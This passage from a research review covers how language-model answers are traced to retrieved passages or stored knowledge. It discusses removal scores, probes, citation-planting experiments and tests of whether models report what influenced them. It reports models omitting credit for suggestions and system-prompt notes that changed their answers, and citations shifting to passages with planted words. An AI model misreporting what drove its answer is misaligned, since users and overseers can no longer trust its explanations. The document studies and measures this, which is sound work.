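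After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell, as expected from the bridge example. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. This stability may not be a strength, because a passage containing the answer will probably resemble the answer in the model's internal representations whether or not the model needed the passage. TokenShapley also predicted removal effects poorly on ordinary questions. Its LDS on HotpotQA was 0.11 or 0.12, depending on the model, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 for ContextCite.

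The order of the passages also changed. Trinh and colleagues compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning with a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Half of its weight depends on whether both rankings put the same passage first, a quarter on how far their top two overlap, and so on down the list. The averages ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so for some methods the two rankings were hardly more similar than chance would predict.

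Masking alone does not explain why the order of the scores changed so much, because the order would have stayed the same if fine-tuning had shrunk every score in proportion. The order could have changed because the model knew three of the passages and not the other three, because the scores were small to begin with and varied randomly, or because fine-tuning changed the model in other ways. A control model fine-tuned on unrelated documents would help to separate these explanations.

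### How little the passages helped

Trinh and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked passages helped the original models choose the right answer. They began with the gain from context, which is the accuracy with all six passages minus the accuracy with none, and calculated two ratios:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / gain

removal impact = (accuracy with all six − accuracy without the top passages) / gain

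Utility measures whether the top passages are sufficient, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. Each method's quality score is the geometric mean of the two. Its total score is the harmonic mean of quality and ranking consistency, so a method must do well on both to get a high total.

Dividing by the gain makes these ratios unstable if the gain is small, and it seems to have been very small. Trinh and colleagues do not report the gain, but on LLaMA3-8B, every ratio for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding. If they calculated the ratios from accuracies rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, as in the figures they do report, the gain was probably 0.8 points, or about 16 of the 1,987 questions. A difference of one eighth between two methods would then be about two questions. The ratios for Qwen3-8B are consistent with a gain of 4.3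 points. TokenShapley's ratios on LLaMA3-8B do not fit the pattern, so this is only an inference.

If it is right, all six passages together raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from about 42% to 43%. The model's correct answers hardly depended on the passages even before fine-tuning, so there was little dependence for stored knowledge to hide. The probabilities could still have shifted, and the drop in the scores suggests they did.

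The final test used each method's scores to classify passages as stored knowledge (from the fine-tuning collection) or context (from the other collection). AttriBoT and TokenShapley, for example, labelled a passage as context if it received at least an equal share of the total score. TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B had the best result, with 52% of labels correct, while guessing would get half right.

This test may have been nearly impossible to pass. It used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without any passages, so the model needed neither the familiar nor the unfamiliar ones. The labels also record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it, and a model can rely on a familiar passage more than an unfamiliar one. The near-chance result therefore shows that these scores do not reveal a passage's origin, but it does not settle whether they reveal use.

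### Replacing the answer instead of removing it

One way around masking is to change the fact in the passage and see whether the model follows. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind with simple facts, such as the language of a book. The score compares the probabilities of the false and true answers:

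Y = log [P(false answer | context) / P(true answer | context)]

The effect of the passage is the change in Y when the false answer replaces the true one in the text. In the bridge example, suppose that with the original passage, the model that knows the year gives it a probability of 0.93 and gives a false year 0.01. Y is then −4.53. If the edited passage states the false year and the probabilities become 0.15 for the true year and 0.80 for the false one, Y rises to 1.67. This shift of 6.2 is large, although removing the passage would have lowered the true year's probability by only 0.03. A model that ignored the passage would show no shift.

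Like the substitution experiment by Abbas and colleagues, this one tests only how the model handles a passage that contradicts its memory.

### Looking for traces of training

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, use their title phrase for cases in which a model could have produced the same text from a passage or from memory, so the output cannot reveal the source. They looked for a difference inside the model. They ran each query with and without a document and recorded the model's state h at the last token, in a selection of layers. For each layer ℓ, they measured how far the document moved that state along a chosen direction v:

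shift_ℓ = (h_ℓ with the document − h_ℓ without it) · v_ℓ

The direction is the one along which these shifts varied most in a set of calibration examples. A simple classifier then used the shifts to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

The researchers tested nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, using 250 short Wikipedia passages for each. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random document from the training data above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. Their classifier scored 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the document's text.

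The labels behind these figures are doubtful. A passage counted as seen if it came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and as unseen if it came from after February 2018. The models are several years newer than the later date, so their training data probably included many of the "unseen" passages. The classifier may have detected how old a passage was or how often its subject appeared in the training data. It kept most of its performance when the passages were matched by topic, but they still differed in date.

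On another dataset, MIMIR, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to a confound, the difference in origin between the seen and unseen texts. That explanation is hard to accept, since such a difference should make the two groups easier to tell apart.

Even reliable labels would show only whether the model saw a document in training. It could still answer by reading a document it had seen, or by recalling a related fact when given one it had not. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not certify which source any single answer came from.

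### Training a probe to recognise the source

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, trained probes to tell answers taken from the prompt from those taken from stored knowledge. Their prompts contradicted what the model knew, so the answer itself revealed its source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this mixes up the source of an answer with how the model resolves a conflict. They built training examples in which the model had only one source available:

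1. Choose a name in a Wikipedia passage and test in three ways whether the model can supply it without the passage.
2. If any test succeeds, treat the name as known and delete it from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
3. If all three fail, keep the name in the passage and delete a different one, so the model has to read it.
4. Have the model complete a sentence that calls for the name, and record its state in every layer.

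The main probe takes a weighted average of the layers' states and passes it through a logistic function σ:

p(stored knowledge) = σ(w · Σ_ℓ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

Training determines the layer weights α_ℓ, the vector w and the constant b. On new examples from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, this probe reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 using the state at the first word of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 using the state at the end of the name. Classifiers that saw only the passages' text scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone partly predicted the correct label.

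The probe was then tested on questions that the model could answer from memory and whose passage also contained the answer. Removing the passage cannot show which source the model used in these cases. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, models followed the edited passage on about the same share of questions that they could answer from memory. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the questions and the set of models differed, but both results suggest that models usually take the answer from the passage even when they could answer from memory.

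The 87.1% has no independent check, because nobody knows which source the model used for any of those answers. In the training data, the name also appeared in every passage the model had to read from and in none of the passages in the recall examples, so a probe could do well just by detecting that the answer had appeared in the prompt.

Brink and colleagues tested this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated paragraph. The main probe's accuracy fell to 72.4%, and a more complex probe's fell to 54.1%, close to chance. The main probe therefore detects more than the presence of the answer in the text, though that presence affects its results. Some of the apparent errors may be correct, if the model copied the answer from the unrelated paragraph. In a separate test with randomly chosen paragraphs, the probe attributed 92% of known answers to stored knowledge, so it does not simply respond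 to the presence of text.

Prompts that contradict the model's knowledge are a better test, because both sources are available and the answer shows which one the model used. On these prompts, the probe of Tighidet and colleagues scored 0.64 to 0.76, while this probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, well above guessing but clearly below its score when only one source was available. It also gives a single result for the whole answer, so it cannot show which of ten passages the model used.

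### Blocking the path from the passage

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, left the passage in place and intervened inside the model. They used 1,209 simple facts of a kind that language models can often complete from memory, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a short passage containing the answer exactly once. They then stopped the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, from attending to the answer in the passage.

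Blocking attention to the answer in the passage lowered the answer's probability by up to 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2. Blocking attention to the subject of the question, "The Space Needle", lowered it by less than 5%. If the models had been answering from memory alone, blocking the answer in the passage should have made little difference, so some of the information came from the passage. The probability that remained may reflect stored knowledge, or other tokens in the prompt that had already picked up the answer.

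Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the models hardly use stored knowledge when a passage is available, but their evidence for this is weaker. If the passage also names the Space Needle, the model could recall the city from that mention even when the name in the question is blocked.

In a second test, they corrupted part of the input and then restored the model's original activity at single points to see how much of the answer's probability came back. On 50 examples with Llama-2, restoring the activity at the subject brought back 0.20 without a passage and only about 0.04 with one. But they corrupted just the subject in the first case, and the subject and the entire passage in the second. Restoring a single point would probably recover less when more of the input was corrupted, however much the model used its memory.

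### Gradients and attention on known facts

A removal experiment compares prompts with and without the passage, whereas gradient and attention maps are computed only from the prompt that includes it. In the bridge example, both models give the correct year a probability of 0.93 when they have the passage. Whether a gradient would reveal passage use in the model that already knows the year depends on how that model combines the passage with its memory. If it adds evidence from the two, the passage could receive a similar gradient in both models, and the map would show use that removal misses. If either source is enough on its own, the gradient may also be near zero, as with two interchangeable passages.

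Plain attention weights on a passage could stay high whether or not the model already knows the answer. A high weight would not show that the model relied on the passage, because the model may attend to it and then answer from memory. Head weights learned from removal data could miss the model's use of a passage entirely if the model already knew many of the training answers.

Yu and colleagues compared gradients and attention on their seen and unseen documents. Attention to the document distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.78 to 0.85 on three models, while the size of the gradient gave exactly 0.500 on all three. A measure with the same value for every document would give that result, so an error in the computation is a plausible explanation. The comparison tested whether each measure could separate whole documents by presumed exposure, and did not rank passages by their influence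 on an answer.

Internal measurements can therefore show, at least on average, that a model uses a passage even when removing it changes the answer little. Blocking attention gives the most direct evidence, because it changes the model's access to the passage while leaving the passage in place. When the passage and the model's memory agree, none of these studies can confirm which one a single answer came from. They also do not show whether a saliency map still ranks the right passage first once the model knows the fact. The paired models of Trinh and colleagues would allow that test if the original model needed the passages to answer. One could compute the map before and after fine-tuning, then edit the passage to see whether the model still followed it.

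## Planting experiments: whether citations follow the source or matching words

Removal and editing experiments investigate where an answer came from. Planting experiments investigate the citation itself, by testing whether a few matching words can make a model cite a passage that doesn't support its claim:

1. The model answers a question from numbered passages and cites them.
2. Researchers copy a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
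3. They run the model again and check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

The passage that supports the claim stays in the prompt, so a model that chooses citations by content has little reason to change them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that says he played the Joker in the 2008 film. Another of the five passages was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. They added four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of this summary and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary instead of the passage about Ledger.

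Khan and Bhuyan write that an altered passage shares only the planted words with the claim, but the passage in this example was already about Batman and the Joker. A summary that mentions the Joker and ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating that Ledger plays the Joker, though it still doesn't mention the film.

### What "up to 57%" counts

Wallat and colleagues introduced this test in December 2024 and published an extended version in July 2025. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They ran a compressed version of the model on 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Each prompt contained five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens.

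Cohere's prompt template has the model predict which passages are relevant, predict which it will cite, write an answer without citations, and then write one with citations. Because the model has already written an answer before it adds citations, they may be more of an afterthought than those of a model that writes both together.

Wallat and colleagues took cited phrases, typically about four tokens long, from the answers and planted them in three kinds of passage. The last two columns show citations as a share of the tests in which the phrase reappeared and as a share of all tests.

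| Where they planted the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage for it | Share of reappearances | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

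The "up to 57%" figure is therefore 273 out of 476. It excludes the 226 tests in which the phrase did not reappear, because the new answer then had no matching citation to compare. Excluding them is reasonable but could bias the result, since planting a phrase may make it more likely to reappear.

The figure counts added citations as well as moved ones. When Wallat and colleagues asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they planted "Carl Weathers" in a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage along with the two passages it had cited before. Command R+ cites about three documents per statement on average, so an extra citation doesn't necessarily replace a good one.

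The 57% also does not estimate how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use, when nobody has planted anything. The abstract makes this unclear by stating that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) goes further and presents the figure as the share of citations in current systems that models attach to answers they produced from memory.

The experiment did not establish that the answers came from memory, and one check in the published version is evidence against that explanation. Wallat and colleagues took the cases in which the model had cited the altered passage and asked the question again with fewer passages. In the 273 cases behind the 57%, the model repeated the phrase 111 times when given all the passages it had originally cited for it, 100 times when given one of them, and 57 times when given the altered passage alone.

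They conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim, which seems right. But if the model could answer from memory, it should have been able to do so with any passage in the prompt. It usually did not give the answer, even though the altered passage contained the exact phrase. Cohere trained the model to answer from documents, so it may have memorized the answer but not given it, or worded it differently. Still, the check gives little support to the idea that the original answer came from memory.

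### What the control run adds

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a comparison that Wallat and colleagues had not made. They ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Their prompt contained five passages and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by replacing the original citation. The text they planted in the altered passage was the statement's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in characters. To score the new answer, they checked the citation of the sentence that shared the most words with the original statement.

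The table shows the results for passages that the search had returned but the answer had not cited.

| Dataset | Cited with words planted | Cited without | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% |

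The first three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan summarise their results by saying that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. All these rates come from prompts with planted words. They don't know whether the low rate on RAGTruth is due to its web text, its longer answers or something else.

The control is zero here by design. The researchers chose the passage because the model's original answer did not cite it. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the software always picked the most likely token, so the model wrote the same answer again.

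The control made a large difference when they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in the new answer in 58 of 69 cases (84%). Without planted words, it cited the passage in all 69 cases because of that other sentence, so the 84% is not evidence that planted words attract citations. When they counted only citations in the sentence that matched the original statement, the model cited the passage in 9 of 69 cases with planted words and 0 of 69 without.

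Wallat and colleagues say they counted citations for the planted phrase itself, so their 55% for this kind of passage should not have the same fault. If Command R+ always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a control run for their 57% would also have given zero.

A control with no added words doesn't separate the effect of matching words from the effect of adding any text, because any change to a prompt can shift a model's output. A better control would add four unrelated words to the same passage.

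In another test, Khan and Bhuyan replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question, and ran the model with and without planted words. Across all models and datasets, the foreign passage was cited in only 17 of 7,625 runs without planted words. With them, Qwen cited it for 10.8% of statements on Natural Questions. Swapping in a passage changes the prompt more than adding four words does, yet the swap alone rarely led to a citation, so the matching words themselves must matter.

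The gap between 57% for Command R+ and 14% for Qwen doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully. Command R+ could add a citation, whereas Qwen had to give one up, and Khan and Bhuyan kept answers in which the planted phrase did not reappear.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers train some models to search the web or a document collection in several steps before answering. Many use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this training changes how models cite. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, and gave all four the same passages.

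| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ statistically significantly from the original model on any of the four datasets. R-Search had a higher rate on all four, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was significant. That difference was no longer significant when the researchers used foreign passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer. The lack of improvement makes sense, because an agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward.

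The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more. That is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, and the rate on RAGTruth was too low to fall by that much. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 6.9 points lower to 4.2 points higher, so the training may have prevented almost half of the moved citations there, or none of them.

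The agents were also working in unfamiliar conditions, because they were trained to run their own searches and Khan and Bhuyan switched searching off to give every model the same evidence. They instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer, and Search-R1 did so for 42% of Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model. They also discarded any answer that broke the rule of one citation per sentence. That left 238 of the 499 questions for Search-R1 and 315 for the original model, so the two models' rates come from partly different questions.

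Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model might learn to ignore stray text there without getting better at citing the passages it used.

### What a moved citation shows

If a model's citation moves to the planted passage, surface wording can determine which passage the model cites, even when a better source is in the prompt. The original citation may still have been faithful.

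Suppose a model takes its answer from passage 1, then cites whichever passage shares the most words with its sentence. It will usually cite passage 1, because the words came from there. This citation meets Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, since the passage both supports the claim and influenced it. Planting the same words in passage 4 would move the citation, but the original answer would still have come from passage 1. The planting test checks their further condition about irrelevant text, which concerns how the model chooses its citations, not where its answer came from.

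The new citation is ambiguous too. It is incorrect because the cartoon summary doesn't support the claim about the film, but the planted words may have influenced the second answer, in which case the citation partly reflects what the model used. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a similar possibility. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cited passage did contain the words, so the model may have been following instructions. They had not checked individual cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

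Citations that stay in place can also be unfaithful. A model could answer from memory, look for a passage with the right meaning, and keep citing the one about Heath Ledger whatever anyone planted elsewhere. And many of the moved citations probably belonged to answers the model had read from a passage, as Qwen2.5-7B usually did in Abbas and colleagues' substitution experiment. So the rate of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower than the rate of moved ones.

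Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, could settle some of these cases. If the second answer became unlikely without the passage about Ledger but not without the cartoon summary, the new citation would not identify the passage the answer depended on. A saliency map that had passed removal tests on that model could be used for the same comparison. Neither planting study compared citations with each passage's influence on the answer in this way.

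The models probably use other cues besides matching words. Planted words attracted more citations in passages that the search had returned for the question than in unrelated passages (57% versus 12% for Command R+, and 14.0% versus 10.8% for Qwen on Natural Questions). This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tends to cite documents that contain the name in the question, as retrieved passages usually do.

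Van Dort and Heuss also changed citations without changing the text. They amplified by 20% the parts of the model that promoted citing, which restored more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out and barely affected the accuracy of its answers. Weakening the parts that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

### Larger and deployed models

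Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, ran a related test on an early version of GPT-4 and two smaller open models. They left the passages unchanged and varied a label identifying each passage's author as a human or a language model. Each question had one relevant passage, and the irrelevant passages always had the opposite label.

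On 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset with human-written relevant passages, GPT-4 cited the relevant passage 72.2% of the time when it was labeled "human" and 65.0% when it was labeled "LLM". The share of correct answers changed much less, from 77.6% to 75.8%. When a language model had rewritten the relevant passages, GPT-4 still cited them more often under the "human" label, and the smaller models also cited passages more often under that label.

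A false label can therefore change which passages a model cites, much as planted words can. But preferring a human source can be reasonable, and the experiment did not test which passage the answers came from. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

The effect of planted words would be harder to test in a deployed search assistant because its citations vary so much without them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that when ChatGPT answered the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by 15%. Overlap here is the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both sets, so two answers with ten citations each would share two or three. The search queries ChatGPT wrote overlapped by 2.7%. A planted page could gain or lose a citation by chance, or because the assistant no longer retrieved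 the page that competed with it. Researchers would need many runs with and without the planted words, and a record of which pages the assistant retrieved in each run.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) shows that researchers can obtain such records. It traces the queries, candidate pages and final citations in ChatGPT's web version, but plants nothing. Other researchers alter pages, mostly to learn how to make them more visible in AI answers. Their experiments can show which changes attract citations, but a page can be cited without having supplied the answer.

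## Withholding experiments: whether models report what changed their answers

A few matching words can change which passage a model cites without changing its answer, so citations are weak evidence of what the answer depended on. In withholding experiments, researchers instead ask the model what it relied on and compare its reply with the answers it gives when a piece of information is missing.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, ran such a test in four steps:

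1. The model receives a question along with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's hesitant guess.
2. It answers, and adds a final line naming any information the answer depends on, or "none" if it answered from its own knowledge alone.
3. The researchers remove the information and have the model answer the question four more times.
4. They compare the final line with what the removal showed.

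The information counts as influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to, and gave that answer in at most one of the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model gave a different answer, or if it gave the answer the information pointed to but also did so in at least three of the four runs without it. The researchers drop cases where the model gave that answer both with the information and in two of the four runs without it.

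A model can fail to credit information that influenced its answer (an omission) or credit information that did not (a false attribution). In an example of omission, a trained version of Qwen3-8B was asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, and the user wrongly suggested J.R. Ewing. The model answered "J.R. Ewing" and wrote that it had relied on nothing, but without the suggestion it answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times. In an example of false attribution, the user correctly suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model credited the user and said it would not have given this answer otherwise, but it answered "32" all four times without the suggestion.

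This definition of influence excludes some cases in which the answer depends on the suggestion. If a wrong suggestion prompts the model to correct a mistake it would otherwise have made, the suggestion has changed the answer but counts as non-influential because the model did not adopt it.

### Balanced accuracy

Zhou and colleagues summarise both kinds of error in one number:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential pieces credited + share of non-influential pieces not credited)

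GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the user suggestions that had influenced it and 23% of those that had not, leaving 77% of the non-influential ones uncredited. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.55 + 0.77) = 0.66. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.71 + 0.35) = 0.53. A model that always credited the user, or never did, would score 0.50.

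Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because only 270 of about 3,400 suggestions influenced GPT-5.5. A model that always wrote "none" would be right about 92% of the time. The rarity of influence also makes credits less reliable. At these rates, GPT-5.5 credited the user correctly about 150 times and falsely about 700 times, so fewer than one in five of its credits were right.

### User suggestions

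Zhou and colleagues tested eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions. Each question appeared once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

Most of the models were far more likely to omit an influential suggestion than to credit one that had made no difference. Nine of the eleven credited 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10%, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. The models rarely disclosed the influence elsewhere in their responses either.

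These figures all concern suggestions from a user, which the models usually ignored. Wrong suggestions influenced the commercial models on 0.6–5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1–11.8% of questions about misconceptions. The results don't show how well these models would report their reliance on retrieved documents.

### Retrieved passages

To test the influence of passages, Zhou and colleagues used 200 science questions from FaithEval, a benchmark whose passages argue for wrong answers. They tested only open-weight models, and judged each passage's influence using one answer generated without it instead of four.

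Before any training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of influential cases but also in 65% of non-influential ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66. It made the opposite error with user suggestions on trivia questions, which it credited in 0% of influential cases and 1% of non-influential ones. A second benchmark, RAMDocs, had only five to eight influential cases, too few to score.

The FaithEval passages argue for wrong answers, so most of the passages that had no influence were probably ones whose answer the model did not give. The test therefore provides little evidence about post-rationalized citations, where the passage is true and the model could have stated its content without it.

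### Training the final line

Rewarding search agents only for correct answers did not noticeably improve their citations. Zhou and colleagues instead train the model to report what influenced its answer, using a method they call CREDIT. The model answers training questions with added information, and four answers it gives without that information show whether it was influential. The software then rewrites only the final line of the response, leaving the reasoning and answer unchanged. If the information was influential, the new line names it and states that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line reads "none". The researchers then fine-tune the model on the edited responses.

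No human labels the examples. The 27,498 examples for Qwen3-8B cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI system. The table gives balanced accuracy on user suggestions before and after training. The last column includes only answers that matched the suggestion.

| Model | 105 trivia questions | All 1,708 questions | All 1,708, matching answers only, after training |
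|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.69 → 0.81 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.59 → 0.79 | 0.71 |

On the 105 questions, the trained Qwen3-8B omitted 14% of influential suggestions and falsely credited 14% of the others. The comparison with the commercial models is fairer on the 1,708 questions, where all four trained models beat the best commercial score of 0.66, though the commercial models had no such training.

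A reader could do about as well on this measure by assuming that the suggestion mattered whenever the answer matched it. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, and it beats CREDIT for both DeepSeek models on the 1,708 questions. It works because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. When the suggestion is right, a match may only mean that the model knew the answer, and the rule scores 0.53–0.58 for the two Qwen models. The last column is therefore the best evidence that the final line adds information, because the rule can score only 0.50 among matching answers, while the trained models score 0.69–0.75.

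When the researchers attached each new final line to a randomly chosen example, the trained model scored 0.50, so the gain came from the labels rather than from practice in writing the line.

### Remaining errors

The trained Qwen3-8B made 339 errors in 2,121 scored responses across user suggestions and five other kinds of information. Of these errors, 197 were omissions and 142 were false attributions. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 of each. In 48 of the 50 false attributions, the model would have given the same answer without the information, as with the Monopoly houses. In 32 of the 50 omissions, it presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge, as with J.R. Ewing.

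A few errors came from the labels. In one, the suggestion was "raindrops" and the answers without the suggestion included "rain", which the software counted as a different answer. The annotators doubted 8 of the 100 labels.

The model made more errors when it was unsure. Among answers that matched information that had not influenced them, the model falsely credited that information in 16% of cases where all four runs without it gave the same answer, and in 40% of cases where only three did.

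Training also made contradictions more common. The model often drafts its final line while reasoning, and CREDIT leaves that draft alone. Among responses with a draft, the share whose final line contradicted it rose from 2% before training to 26% afterwards.

### Transfer to other kinds of information

The next table shows how Qwen3-8B treated each kind of information. The passages come from FaithEval, and the other rows use the 105 trivia questions.

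| Information | Used in training | Credited before training, influential / non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0% / 1% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Retrieved passage | Yes | 98% / 65% | 0.66 → 0.77–0.84 |
| Tool output | Yes | 94% / 49% | 0.72 → 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 16% / 4% | 0.56 → 0.81 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | No | 55% / 52% | 0.51 → 0.75 |
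| User claiming expertise | No | 89% / 52% | 0.68 → 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 29% / 6% | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Before training, whether Qwen3-8B credited a source depended more on the type of source than on its influence on the answer. The model credited tool outputs that had made no difference about half the time, and never credited the user suggestions that had changed its answer.

After training, the model still credited 86–92% of influential passages but only 21–38% of the others. It also improved on two kinds of information it had not seen in training. The gain on metadata is less certain, because the gain falls from 0.24 to 0.13 if copying the metadata tag counts as crediting the metadata.

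Training barely improved how well the model reported the influence of notes in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. In a further test, a note stated a wrong answer and the trained model followed it almost every time, but it acknowledged such notes in only 2% of the cases where they influenced its answer. Training on user suggestions alone made the model's other reports worse, and the score for reports about tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

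Retrieval usually supplies several passages, which makes it harder for a model to report what changed its answer. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.64 to 0.75 on 500 new questions. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two trained Qwen models named it 8–9% of the time.

### Acknowledgment in the reasoning

Earlier work trained models to acknowledge influences in their written reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reproduced this on Qwen3-8B by adding a sentence to the reasoning, in cases where the user's suggestion had influenced the answer, that said it was doing so. After training, reports of influence in the model's reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but those in its final line stayed at 0.50, which is chance level, so users who saw only the answer still couldn't tell whether the suggestion had influenced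 it.

The training examples might have caused this. They kept the model's original final line, which said "none" in 59% of the influential examples, so the model may have learned to write "none". The researchers therefore repeated the training without teaching the model the final line. The reasoning scored 0.73 and the final line 0.50 again, with none of the 52 influential suggestions credited.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap when they inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's decision changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about someone finishing a colleague's report might change the model's judgment of the motive. Ordinary fine-tuning taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict which insertions would change their decisions, but the models still did poorly at mentioning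 those words in their explanations.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations for mentioning the inserted word if and only if it had changed the decision. The correlation between mention and influence rose from near zero to as high as 0.664, where 1 is perfect agreement. Training on one kind of insertion generally transferred poorly to another.

When Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this reward, balanced accuracy reached only 0.51. They had not balanced influential and non-influential examples, and about 79% of the answers during training were non-influential, so a model that never credited anything would get most of the reward. Because they left out this balancing and other parts of the original set-up, they draw no conclusion about Cheah and colleagues' method.

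### Rewarding citations by their removal effects

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, apply a similar idea to citations. Their reward measures how the probability of a statement r changes when someone removes the cited sentences E from the context C, and when someone keeps only those sentences:

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

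reward = drop + hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.8 with the full context, 0.2 without the cited sentences and 0.6 with only those sentences. The drop is 1.39, the hold is −0.29 and the reward is 1.10.

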